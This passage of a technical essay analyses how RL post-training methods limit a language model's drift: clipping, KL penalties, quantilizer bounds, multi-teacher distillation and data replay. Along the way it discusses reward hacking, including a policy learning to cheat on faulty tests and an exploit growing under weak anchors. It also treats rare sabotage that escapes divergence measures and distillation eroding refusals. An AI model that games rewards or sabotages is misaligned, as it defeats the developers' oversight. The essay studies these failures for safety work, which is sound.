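The two rules restrict different changes. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the ratio is 10, outside PPO's usual band of 0.8 to 1.2, but the total variation is only 0.0009. If a token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.75, the ratio is 0.83, inside the band, but the total variation is 0.15. Small numerical differences between the generation and training software can produce large ratios for rare tokens, so DPPO's rule makes sense for stability.

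A limit on total variation relaxes the constraint that the safety argument depends on. A quantilizer caps the density ratio, so no output can become more than a fixed number of times likelier than it was. Total variation doesn't account for how rare an output was before. With an illustrative limit of 0.1, a one-in-a-million token could reach a probability of about 10 percent in a single round, a 100,000-fold increase.

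K2.5 discards a token's gradient if the log ratio between the current policy and the sampling policy leaves a set interval in either direction, regardless of the response's reward. PPO's clipping, in contrast, depends on whether the reward favors raising or lowering the token's probability. DeepSeek-V3.2 adds a rule for whole responses to its ordinary clipping. It excludes a response if its reward was below average and the average log ratio of the sampling policy to the current one exceeds a threshold. The rule never excludes above-average responses, so it does not limit movement toward them.

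DeepSeek also tries to prevent the software mismatch. V3.2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. A tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks the model selects and abruptly change the probabilities. DeepSeek therefore records the selection during generation and reuses it during training, which it found crucial for stability.

None of these measures limits the total drift over a run. A mask isn't even a strict limit within a round, because it removes the gradient from one token while the gradients from others change the same weights. But suppose that every round did respect its limit exactly. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so unlike KL divergence, the changes in each round do give a bound on the whole:

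TV(πₙ, π₀) ≤ TV(πₙ, πₙ₋₁) + … + TV(π₁, π₀).

With a limit of 0.1 per round, the right-hand side reaches 1 after ten rounds. Total variation cannot exceed 1, so the bound places no limit on change from then on. By comparison, DeepSeek trained V3.2 for thousands of steps.

K2.5's penalty on each token is τ times the squared log ratio, which for small changes averages about twice the KL divergence. If a token's log probability moves by D in total, over n equal rounds, the penalties add up to

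n × τ(D/n)² = τD²/n.

Limits on how far the policy moves in each round control its speed but not where it ends up. A move of 10 nats in one round incurs a penalty of 100τ, while the same move spread evenly over 1,000 rounds incurs 0.1τ in total. The penalty has no gradient at the start of a round because the policy and the sampling policy are the same model then, apart from software differences. A fixed reference model would already be pulling the policy back at that point.

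### Why on-policy training tends to stay close

Reinforcement learning often changes a model less than expected, even without a reference model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own responses, favors solutions close to the starting model. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and a seven-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, which used a yes-or-no reward and no KL penalty.

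The researchers trained dozens of models with each method, using different settings, because a difference between any two models might only reflect how long each had trained. They then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new task and unrelated benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, scores on the unrelated benchmarks stayed almost unchanged as the new skill improved. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but lost older abilities, most severely in mathematics.

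To find out what predicts this forgetting, they used a small network that classified handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different output distributions were equally accurate. They measured forgetting by the network's accuracy on clothing images it had learned earlier. In this toy task, the divergence from the original network, measured on the new task, explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, which is the figure Lambert quotes. In the language models, it explained 71 percent.

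In the toy task, measures of how much the weights had changed explained only 34 to 58 percent of the variation in forgetting, which is a reason for caution about methods that average weights to preserve behavior. Supervised fine-tuning also caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the network's original outputs. The reduction in forgetting therefore comes from learning a distribution close to the original, and reinforcement learning is one way to find one. In a test on chemistry questions, methods that trained on the model's own responses did well with or without negative examples, so sampling from the model mattered more than including negative examples.

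Shenfeld and colleagues support this with a theorem. For a yes-or-no reward, under suitable conditions, policy gradient converges to the policy closest in divergence to the starting model among those that always succeed. If the model can represent every distribution, that policy is the starting model conditioned on success. This is the same quantilizer that exact resets approach, but here policy gradient converges to it without a reference model in the objective.

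Real training differs somewhat from the theorem's version of policy gradient. In the theorem, each update conditions the current policy on success and then fits the nearest distribution the model can represent. Ordinary gradient steps favor answers that are already common, as in coverage collapse. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30 percent of the time, another correct answer 10 percent and a wrong answer 60 percent. Conditioning on success would leave the correct answers at 75 and 25 percent. With plain policy gradient and a separate score for each answer, the more common correct answer makes up 96 percent of correct output by the time accuracy reaches 99 percent. It is then 3.2 times as likely as at the start, above the quantilizer's cap of 2.5. With thousands of correct phrasings instead of two, concentrating on one could exceed the cap by far more.

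The successful policy nearest the starting model can also be a bad one. If a coding task's tests are wrong, so that only a program that cheats can pass them, the nearest policy that always passes cheats every time, even if the starting model rarely did. A preference for nearby solutions selects among the policies that earn the reward, but it doesn't limit how far away the nearest one is. Training on the next task then starts from the new policy, with no preference for staying near the original model.

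The divergence that best predicts forgetting, KL(π₀ ‖ π), can also stay small when a policy becomes unsafe. It averages over the original model's outputs, so it is large when the new policy loses something the original often did. If training makes the policy follow the original model 99 percent of the time and commit sabotage the other 1 percent, this divergence is at most about 0.01 nats, however rare sabotage was before. Shenfeld and colleagues also didn't test methods that learn from outdated copies of the policy, which are now common in training agents, and they don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

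### Few changed tokens, large changes in behavior

*Sparse but Critical* supports the idea that reinforcement learning changes models selectively. The Qwen Pilot Team compared the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained on verifiable rewards, one with DAPO and one with SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe with tighter constraints. The trained models wrote 32 responses to each problem from AIME 2024. At every position in these responses, the team compared the trained and pretrained models' next-token probabilities given the same preceding text.

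The measure was Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages each model's KL divergence from a 50/50 mixture of the two and never exceeds log 2. The divergence was near zero at more than 83 percent of positions with DAPO and more than 98 percent with SimpleRL. Supervised fine-tuning of the same pretrained model changed many more positions. Where the trained and pretrained models clearly differed, the trained model's top choice was among the pretrained model's top three more than 80 percent of the time with DAPO and more than 90 percent with SimpleRL.

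To test how much the few changed positions matter, the team generated the response with one model but took tokens from the other wherever the two diverged strongly. The counts below exclude cases where both models would have produced the same token.

| Main model | Source of substituted tokens | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
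| SimpleRL | Pretrained | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Pretrained | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Pretrained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Substituting a few dozen tokens was enough to raise the pretrained model to SimpleRL's accuracy or to eliminate that gain. The substituted tokens that made DAPO's and SimpleRL's solutions fail mostly looked reasonable in context. The effect grew steadily with the number of substitutions, so the gains came from many small decisions.

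This is good evidence that the pretrained model already contained most of the steps that the trained models use. As with supervised fine-tuning, it is poor evidence that the models are close in the sense a quantilizer requires, because per-token density ratios multiply over a response. Doubling the probability of the chosen token at 280 positions would make the whole response about 10^84 times as likely.

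Tighter clipping doesn't reliably reduce the largest changes. One comparison used two DAPO runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same data, one with an upper clipping limit of 1.2 and the other with 1.28. The tighter limit left more positions almost unchanged, but the divergence at the most affected positions was larger.

The measure is also insensitive to rare outputs. If a token's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred and the other tokens keep their proportions, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.0035. The team counts anything below 0.01 as low divergence in its word lists, so a 10,000-fold increase at one position would fall in the same group as no change.

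## Distillation toward specialised teachers

Training one model on mathematics, coding, conversation and safety at the same time can make these skills interfere with one another. In 2026, several developers of open-weight models adopted a similar solution. They train copies of a model as specialists, each with its own data and rewards, and then train a single student model to match these teachers on responses that the student writes. This method is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. It brings back a KL term that many recipes omit during reinforcement learning, but a teacher already optimized by earlier training takes the place of the reference model.

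### One training step

Let π_T be the teacher for prompt x. The student π minimizes KL(π ‖ π_T), averaged over its own responses. This KL has the same direction as the usual penalty toward a reference, but the objective normally contains no reward.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this stage for Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters. In each step, the student writes eight responses to each of 512 prompts. The program assigns each response a teacher, which computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in that response. The program measures the divergence between the student's and teacher's predictions at each position, averages it over the batch and adjusts the student's weights to reduce it.

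Suppose a prompt asks for something harmful. The student begins with "Sure" 60 percent of the time, "Sorry" 30 percent and a third token 10 percent. For the teacher, the figures are 1, 98 and 1 percent. The divergence at this position is 2.33 nats, and each token's score changes in proportion to

π(token) × (log(π_T(token)/π(token)) + 2.33).

This comes to −1.06 for "Sure", +1.05 for "Sorry" and almost zero for the third token.

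The factor π(token) limits what the student can learn. If the student almost always began with "Sure" and gave "Sorry" a probability of one in a million, a teacher that gave each a probability of one half would raise the score of "Sorry" by only 0.000014. A teacher therefore has little influence on behavior that the student almost never begins, whether that is a refusal or an exploit. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) measures how much the two models' most likely next tokens overlap on the student's responses, and treats low overlap as a sign that the student will have more difficulty learning from the teacher. Before distillation, Reflection AI fine-tuned its student on the data used for both teachers and on responses generated by the teachers. It found that those responses were important for matching the teachers' performance.

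To save compute, the loss can use only the token that the student sampled, with log(π_T/π) as its reward. In the example, the reward would be −4.1 for "Sure" and +1.2 for "Sorry". The average update is the same, but individual updates are noisier.

### The teacher in the reference's place

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision*, write distillation in the form of KL-regularized training with a frozen reference:

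E[λ log(π_T(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] − KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The reward is the log of how much likelier a response is under the teacher than under the reference, multiplied by λ. At λ = 1 the two log π_ref terms cancel, which leaves −KL(π ‖ π_T). For other values, the formula for the optimal policy gives

π_opt ∝ π_ref^(1−λ) π_T^λ.

Ordinary distillation (λ = 1) thus gives the reference no weight. With λ below 1 the reference keeps some weight, and with λ above 1 the student moves past the teacher. ExOPD sets λ above 1, and its average score was higher than ordinary distillation's in every combination of domains that Tian and colleagues tested. If the teacher were the exact optimum of a run from π_ref with coefficient β, λ = 1.5 would have the same effect as training that teacher at β/1.5.

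In distillation, the logged KL divergence starts high and falls as the student approaches its teacher, whereas in an ordinary run it starts at zero and grows as the policy moves away from its reference. A student that matches its teacher perfectly has zero divergence from the teacher, but its divergence from the SFT model is the same as the teacher's, whether that is 1 nat or 100. Reflection AI found that the SFT model's behavior helps predict the model's behavior after reinforcement learning, but that some traits become far more or far less common during that training.

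The mixed inequality from the discussion of Rényi divergences does give a bound here:

KL(π ‖ π_SFT) ≤ KL(π ‖ π_T) + log(largest density ratio of π_T to π_SFT).

To use it, a developer would have to cap the teacher's density ratios, and neither clipping nor a small KL penalty does that. The first term also covers whole responses, but training programs usually report an average per token.

### Three recipes

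| Model | Teachers | Where the teachers start | Tokens compared at each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten | Pretrained model | All |
| Motif 3 | Seven | One SFT model | The sampled token |
| Beam | Two | One midtrained model | All |

For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek (2026) replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of V3.2 entirely with distillation from specialist models. Each specialist is trained in an area such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks or instruction following, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek compares the student's and teachers' predictions over the full vocabulary because using only the sampled tokens gave noisy gradients and often made training unstable.

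DeepSeek probably uses one teacher for each prompt. Its report describes matching the mathematics specialist on mathematics and the coding specialist on code, and the training program sorts its samples by teacher. The published objective, however, is a weighted sum of the divergences from all the teachers. If that sum were applied to every prompt, it would pull the student toward a geometric mixture of the teachers, as happens with several references.

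Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement, in which all seven teachers and the student start from the same general SFT model. Six teachers were trained with reinforcement learning, some with a small KL penalty toward the SFT model, and the software-engineering teacher had only further fine-tuning. The student's objective omits both the rewards and the reference term, so nothing in the loss keeps the student close to the SFT model.

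Motif's chat teacher covers safety as well as dialogue quality and instruction following. On Korean chat tasks, a response that passes every check earns a reward of 1.5 if it has between 512 and 1,023 tokens, but 0.5 if it has fewer than 256. The student never receives this reward, but it learns to imitate any habits the teacher acquired from it.

Beam has one teacher for reasoning and agent tasks and another, the alignment teacher, for safety, accuracy and helpfulness. Both start from the same midtrained model, which has had further training on selected data after pretraining. The student also starts from that model but goes through its own fine-tuning, so the three don't all come from a single SFT model.

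### Retained abilities and safety

Beam's student kept most of its teachers' abilities. It scored higher than the agentic teacher on SWE-Bench Pro, a software-engineering benchmark (67.1 against 62.2), but lower on DeepSWE, another such benchmark (40.2 against 43.4). On a long-context test that both teachers supervised, the student scored 78.7, the agentic teacher 66.3 and the alignment teacher 78.0. Supervised fine-tuning alone had not recovered both teachers' abilities, even when it used their responses.

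The safety results are less reassuring. In relative terms, reinforcement learning made the alignment teacher refuse 8.3 percent more harmful requests and comply with 10.5 percent fewer harmless ones than its SFT model. Distillation then partly reversed both changes, lowering refusals of harmful requests by 4.4 percent and raising compliance with harmless ones by 9.9 percent. Reflection AI saw the same pattern in earlier versions.

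The 4.4 percent fall matters more than its size suggests, because a safety argument is about the failures. Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests. If that figure comes from the same evaluation as the 4.4 percent fall, the teacher's rate was about 93 percent, and the share of harmful requests that got through rose from about 7 to 11 percent. The fall occurred even though the alignment teacher supervised every safety prompt. Reflection AI doesn't isolate the cause, which could be incomplete matching or the effect of other prompts on the same weights.

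Motif Technologies compares its finished model with other companies' models on agent tasks, coding, reasoning, knowledge and instruction following, but not on harmful requests. The evaluation sections of DeepSeek's report cover similar areas, plus Chinese writing and office work, and none is devoted to safety. Of the three, only Beam's results show how distillation affected a safety-trained teacher's behavior.

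On-policy distillation, which trains the student on its own responses, seems to protect abilities outside the teachers' domains. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters to match teachers with eight billion. On a set of agent tasks, supervised fine-tuning recovered 99.3 percent of the teachers' performance, while on-policy distillation recovered only 73.3 percent. But scores outside those tasks fell by 14.8 points with fine-tuning and by 3.3 with distillation. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that a model forgets less when it learns from its own samples. However, the distilled student also learned less from its teachers, which may partly explain why its other abilities were better preserved.

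### Prompts that belong to two domains

Developers usually choose the teacher for each prompt by task type, before the student has written anything. A request to fix a repository that contains malware is both a coding task and a safety problem. If the router sends it to the coding teacher, the student learns that teacher's response, even if the safety teacher would have been more cautious. After training there is no router, so the student's behavior on a new prompt depends on which teacher's training prompts that prompt resembles.

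Beam assigns mathematics, code and search entirely to the agentic teacher, and safety and conversation entirely to the alignment teacher. For instruction following and long documents, it picks one of the two at random for each response. This weights the two KL terms equally, which again leads to a rescaled geometric mean of the teachers rather than an ordinary average. Suppose a long document contains a harmful request that the agentic teacher would follow 90 percent of the time and the alignment teacher 0.1 percent. If the first token determines whether the model complies, a student that matched the geometric mean would comply 8.7 percent of the time. An ordinary average would give 45 percent, but 8.7 percent is still 87 times the alignment teacher's rate.

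Reflection AI looked for what it calls "split-braining", in which the student switches between its teachers' habits according to the style of the prompt. It placed hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts and found no significant loss of reasoning performance. However, models sometimes did not respond to small changes to the prompt, such as a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they showed the alignment teacher's behavior. The reverse test, which places a harmful request inside a prompt that looks like agent work, is more important for safety. The alignment teacher's training included cases of dangerous tool calls and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material an agent reads), which should help if the student recognizes such cases as safety problems.

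### Conflicts between teachers

Even when every prompt clearly belongs to one domain, all the updates change the same weights. Tian and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 student, and distillation from a medical teacher alone raised its average on medical benchmarks from 41.0 percent to 47.9. When they added a mathematics teacher and routed prompts by domain, the medical average was only 39.5. With a coding teacher instead, it was 40.8. Both scores were below the student's initial average. Combining the mathematics and coding teachers caused no such loss.

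The medical teacher was a separately developed eight-billion-parameter model, while the other two teachers were specialized versions of the student's own model. The conflict may therefore come from the difference between the models rather than from medicine. Teachers with a common ancestor, like Motif's, may conflict less.

Their remedy also has the unassigned teacher score each response. The method strengthens the assigned teacher's signal on a token when both teachers would shift the token's probability in the same direction relative to a frozen reference, and weakens the signal when they disagree. Weakening the signal amounts to setting λ below 1 for that token, so the frozen reference regains some weight there. The method also removes part of any gradient that works against the other teacher. The medical average rose to 48.2 when paired with mathematics and 47.8 when paired with coding.

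*Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (Lin, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the other teachers something closer to a veto. Each token receives a reward of +1 if the assigned teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does and −1 if lower, but 0 if another teacher disagrees by more than a factor of about 2.2. With a mathematics and a coding teacher, this raised accuracy on the programming test LiveCodeBench from 27.9 to 32.9 percent and slightly raised mathematics scores. When any disagreement counted as a veto, more than 90 percent of tokens eventually received 0.

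This rule discards the size of the disagreement, so it lacks KL divergence's heavier penalty on outputs that are very rare under the trusted model.

### A trusted checkpoint as a teacher

A developer could also use a trusted earlier checkpoint as one of the teachers. On prompts where the checkpoint is the only teacher, a student that matched it exactly would cause harm at the same rate. Such a student would be a plain imitator, which is equivalent to a quantilizer with q = 1. An approximate match gives a much weaker guarantee, because even a small divergence can allow a large increase in rare harms.

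If the checkpoint π₀ instead supervises a random share s of the responses to each prompt, and a specialist supervises the rest, the target is π₀^s π_T^(1−s). For a specialist that is the exact optimum of training from π₀ with coefficient β, this becomes

π ∝ π₀ exp((1 − s) r/β).

The checkpoint then acts like a KL penalty with coefficient β/(1 − s). In the earlier ten-stage example, the unwanted output made up 96 percent of the optimized policy's responses. It would make up 13 percent with s = 0.5 and about 0.3 percent with s = 0.9. However, s also weakens everything useful that the specialist learned from its reward.

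*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) reports the closest experiment. Its teacher is SafeLM-1.7B, a model made safer during pretraining, and its student is the conventionally pretrained SmolLM2-1.7B. Distilling on the student's own responses made the student more resistant to attacks than distilling on the teacher's, and largely preserved its usefulness. Training on the teacher's responses could leave the student easier to attack than ordinary safety training did. The teacher can correct the student's mistakes only if the training responses contain them. But SafeLM is not an earlier checkpoint of the student, so the experiment doesn't show whether an earlier checkpoint can restrain a model trained from it.

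A student can learn one of a teacher's habits without the others. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the safety teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but students trained on its refusals of harmful requests answered harmless ones normally. This selectivity is useful when the teacher is overcautious, but when the teacher is a trusted checkpoint, it means that a student's safe behavior on the prompts the teacher supervised is no evidence of safe behavior on other prompts.

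## Pretraining data as an anchor

Developers can also limit drift by continuing to train the policy on text it should still predict well during reinforcement learning, a practice called replay. OpenAI did this with pretraining text for InstructGPT in 2022. More recent projects have replayed hand-picked examples or the model's own correct answers.

### InstructGPT's pretraining term

Reinforcement learning made InstructGPT better at following instructions but worse at several standard language tasks. OpenAI called this loss an "alignment tax" and worried that it would encourage people to use more capable but unaligned models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the remedy, an extra term in the objective:

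E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x))] + γ E_D[log π(d)].

The first average contains the reward and the usual penalty for moving away from the SFT model. In the second, d is a passage drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining data D, and log π(d) is the log probability that the policy assigns to it. The coefficient γ sets the weight of the second average.

For each minibatch, the training program computed the reinforcement learning gradient and the pretraining gradient, multiplied the pretraining gradient by γ = 27.8, and added the two. It used eight pretraining examples for every response, or about two million in total, which doubled the training time. With only four per response, the policy's predictions of pretraining text often got worse during the run.

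The table shows results for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included a few worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT model | RL without pretraining data | RL with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions requiring counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
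| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The pretraining term recovered most or all of the performance lost on these tests during reinforcement learning, and labelers liked the resulting models about as much as those trained without it. It recovered less of the performance lost during supervised fine-tuning. On DROP, without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the SFT model 15.8 and the finished model 15.2. The protection also weakened as training continued. When the team trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuAD v2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

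Even increasing β a hundredfold with pretrained GPT-3 as the reference didn't prevent these losses. On the same 1.3-billion-parameter model, a γ of 20 or more removed the losses on DROP and SQuAD v2 with little reduction in reward. OpenAI concluded that the pretraining data was critical for keeping the pretrained model's capabilities.

However, the two terms differed in both the text they applied to and the kind of change they penalized, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered more. The KL penalty applied to responses to customers' instructions, while the pretraining term applied to web pages, books and other documents, which are closer to the benchmarks.

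The KL penalty was still necessary with the pretraining term included. Human ratings were still poor at β = 0 and at β = 2, and the best values of β were between 0.01 and 0.02.

### Losing old outputs and adding new ones

Like supervised fine-tuning, the pretraining term minimizes a forward KL, which is large when the policy gives low probability to text that is common in the data, whereas the usual penalty is a reverse KL, which is large when the policy often generates text that is unlikely under the reference.

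To compare the two, suppose that the data and the reference model have the same distribution over responses to a prompt. An unwanted output has probability one in a million, and training raises it to 1 percent while keeping the other responses in the same proportions. The forward cost is

KL(reference ‖ π) = 0.000001 log(0.000001/0.01) + 0.999999 log(0.999999/0.99) ≈ 0.010 nats,

and the reverse cost is

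KL(π ‖ reference) = 0.01 log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.082 nats.

The reverse KL is eight times the forward KL, and the gap widens for rarer outputs. If the output had started with a probability of one in a trillion, the reverse KL would be 0.22 nats and the forward KL would still be 0.010, because forward KL reflects little more than the 1 percent of probability that the other responses lost.

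If training instead reduces the probability of a useful response from 1 percent to one in a million, the two penalties swap, with the forward penalty at 0.082 nats and the reverse penalty at 0.010. Data is therefore the better anchor for keeping abilities, while a reference model is better for keeping out new behavior.

The difference is even clearer in the optimal policy. Suppose the objective is E[r(y)] + γ E_D[log π(y)], with data for the same prompt that the reward applies to. Setting the derivative for each response to a constant μ, which makes the probabilities sum to one, gives

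r(y) + γ D(y)/π(y) = μ,

and so π(y) = γ D(y)/(μ − r(y)).

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, μ is at most 1 + γ, so no response's probability can fall below γ/(1 + γ) times its probability in the data. At γ = 0.1, every response keeps at least 9 percent of its original probability, even if its reward is zero. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1, its probability could fall to 0.005 percent of the original.

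But there is no corresponding cap on increases. Suppose an exploit earns 1, everything else earns 0 and the data almost never contains the exploit. If the exploit makes up a share a of the policy's output, the objective is approximately

a + γ log(1 − a),

which is highest at a = 1 − γ. At γ = 0.5, the exploit makes up half of the output, whether its share of the data was one in a million or one in a trillion. A KL penalty with β = 0.5 would raise a one-in-a-million exploit to only about seven in a million. The likelihood of data therefore can't supply the cap that a quantilizer's guarantee requires.

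### Documents and assistant prompts

That calculation assumed that the data covers the prompts on which the policy is optimized, but pretraining text mostly doesn't cover them. It constrains how the model continues an encyclopedia article or a forum thread, while an assistant's replies and tool calls come after a system prompt, a user's request and special formatting that rarely occur in web text. Training on documents affects those replies and tool calls only because the same weights produce them.

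Suppose one pretraining passage in 10,000 resembles an agent's working context, and training makes the policy take a harmful action 1 percent of the time in such contexts. The forward KL divergence is 0.010 nats in those contexts, but only about 0.000001 nats averaged over all the pretraining data. If the policy can distinguish these contexts from the rest of the data, it can predict documents as well as before and still behave very differently as an agent.

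A KL penalty has the opposite gap, since it covers only the prompts used in reinforcement learning. This may be why the strong penalty toward GPT-3 did not preserve InstructGPT's benchmark scores. A developer could close part of the gap in the pretraining data by sampling the reference model's replies to assistant prompts and training on them, but the term would still be a forward KL, which does not cap new behavior.

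InstructGPT's toxicity tests are consistent with this. OpenAI asked models to complete sentences in the most biased and offensive language possible and measured the toxicity of the completions on a scale from 0 to 1. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 0.29. After reinforcement learning, the score was 0.43 without pretraining data and 0.40 with it. For the six-billion-parameter model, adding pretraining data raised the score from 0.38 to 0.51. The models had learned to follow instructions, including instructions to be offensive, and adding pretraining data didn't reliably prevent this.

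Pretraining text can also restore behaviors that developers want to remove. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter model gave true and informative answers 52 percent of the time after reinforcement learning alone, but 29 percent with the pretraining term. For the 175-billion-parameter model, the figures were 75 and 69 percent. Both models still did better than the GPT-3 models of the same sizes, which scored 19 and 25 percent. The pretraining term probably lowers scores because these misconceptions are common in web text, so a model that predicts that text well has to give them some probability.

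### Recent tests of pretraining replay

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can improve performance on the new task, although it is usually seen as a way to avoid forgetting that hinders new learning. They pretrained models with 150 million parameters on web text and fine-tuned them on four million tokens of mathematics, code or instruction data. In some runs, they used fresh web text for part of the fine-tuning stage and shortened pretraining to keep the total number of steps the same.

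The right amount of replay lowered the loss on the new task in all three domains. Without replay, the models would have needed between 1.09 times (code) and 1.87 times (instructions) as much task data to do equally well. Replay helped most when the task was absent from pretraining, and it no longer helped once the researchers moved 75 percent of the task data into pretraining.

Kotha and Liang also tested replay on Llama 3.1 models with eight billion parameters, where it improved web navigation by up to 4.5 percent and accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by 2 percent. For Basque, they replayed a public substitute for Llama's pretraining data. For web navigation, they replayed ordinary instruction-following conversations, because Meta had already tuned the starting model on such data. Replay in the web navigation experiment therefore protects what the model learned in instruction tuning rather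 than the pretrained distribution.

Even a little replay can help with retention. In models with 135 million parameters, *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that using 1 percent general text during post-training improved the trade-off between learning new material and retaining the old. Both projects used supervised training, where the new data is fixed. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own data and can produce outputs that no dataset contains, so these results are better evidence that replay protects against forgetting than that it protects against reward hacking.

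### Curated examples in Kimi K2

Moonshot used a version of InstructGPT's pretraining term to train a much larger model. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), the company selected high-quality samples by hand and added their log probability to the reinforcement learning objective as an auxiliary loss. It wanted to keep the model from forgetting valuable data during joint training on many domains, and from overfitting to the limited set of training tasks. This dataset is K2's only fixed anchor.

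The loss preserves the distribution that Moonshot's staff chose, which may differ greatly from that of the pretrained or SFT model. This is an advantage for safety because people can read a dataset and remove bad examples, whereas they can't inspect every response a reference model might give. If the samples include conversations and agent tasks, they also cover contexts that web documents mostly miss. But a small curated set leaves most prompts uncovered, and among outputs that never appear in it, the loss doesn't penalize dangerous ones more than harmless ones.

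Moonshot credits the loss with much better generalization across domains. Its description gives no figures for that improvement, the number of samples or the weight of the loss, so outsiders can't judge how strong an anchor it was. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) doesn't mention an auxiliary data loss in its account of reinforcement learning, so it's unclear whether Moonshot kept it. Lambert includes InstructGPT's pretraining term in a list of regularizers that mostly served to stabilize one setup and disappeared in the next generation of models.

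### Replaying the model's own successes

A policy can also forget what it learned earlier in the same run. Once the policy solves a problem every time, GRPO gets no training signal from that problem, and updates for other problems can gradually undo what the policy learned. If correct answers become too rare to sample, the policy has no way to relearn them.

Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, call this endogenous forgetting because the policy's own changes cause it even though the set of problems stays fixed. To isolate the cause, they saved the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and used them for ordinary supervised fine-tuning of copies of the original model. One copy was trained on the answers in the order the run had produced them, and another was trained on them in shuffled order.

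For each problem, the team compared the model's final accuracy with its best accuracy at any earlier checkpoint. In all six combinations of model and task, the average drop was larger when the data was in its original order than when it was shuffled. For a Llama model on coding, the drop was 12.4 percentage points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled order. The order of the data can thus cause forgetting even without reinforcement learning.

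Shuffling requires answers from later in training, so a live run can't use it. Shen and colleagues instead store correct answers as the run produces them. At each step, the program draws a batch of these answers and adds 0.1 times their average log probability per token to the objective. The program favors problems on which the policy has recently done poorly, and temporarily lowers the priority of those it has just replayed.

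This term is a forward KL from the stored answers to the policy, except that averaging over tokens gives shorter answers more weight. It preserves the distribution of a growing collection of correct answers from every policy so far, with extra weight on difficult problems. This distribution differs from that of the pretrained model and of any later checkpoint.

The table compares GRPO without a KL penalty to the same method with replay. The last three columns give the percentage of test problems that a model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

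| Task and model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, replay | 64 attempts, before RL | 64 attempts, GRPO | 64 attempts, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Qwen2.5-3B | 23.1 | 25.5 | 63.6 | 54.0 | 62.7 |
| Math, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.7 | 19.9 | 60.2 | 42.7 | 57.8 |
| Math, Qwen3-8B-Base | 34.4 | 41.3 | 77.3 | 68.8 | 75.5 |
| Coding, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 63.0 | 65.2 | 84.8 | 70.3 | 83.7 |
| Coding, Qwen2.5-3B | 66.7 | 67.0 | 85.8 | 80.0 | 83.5 |
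| Coding, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 60.5 | 59.6 | 80.8 | 69.8 | 77.9 |

Replay's main effect here was to preserve coverage. Accuracy on a single attempt changed little in most comparisons, but models trained with replay could still solve nearly as many problems in 64 attempts as before reinforcement learning. The gains were larger on puzzles in which letters stand for digits. Ordinary GRPO stalled within 150 steps and ended at 31.8 percent accuracy, while replay reached 58.6 percent. The model trained without replay had stopped producing correct answers to problems it once solved, so it had fewer and fewer problems to learn from.

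The team also compared replay against a KL penalty toward a fixed reference, with β = 0.001 and 0.01. On mathematics, both values slowed learning but still led to more forgetting than replay, and neither matched replay's accuracy or coverage. On coding, the stronger penalty preserved most of the original coverage but sharply reduced what the policy learned. At learning rates three and six times the usual one for mathematics, training with replay remained stable, while training without it collapsed and a KL penalty didn't reliably prevent the collapse.

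Shen and colleagues attribute this to what each method can protect. A fixed reference can preserve only the abilities the model started with, so it helps most on coding, where the original models could already solve most problems within 64 attempts. It can't protect a solution the policy discovered later, and may even pull the policy away from it. The direction of the KL penalty probably matters too. If the probability of a correct solution falls from 1 percent to one in a million, the reverse KL is 0.010 nats, which at β = 0.01 subtracts only 0.0001 from the objective.

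These are good reasons to prefer replay for keeping abilities, at least for models of up to eight billion parameters on tasks with checkable answers. The experiments didn't include a reference that moves during the run, which could also protect what the model discovers later in training, and they didn't measure safety.

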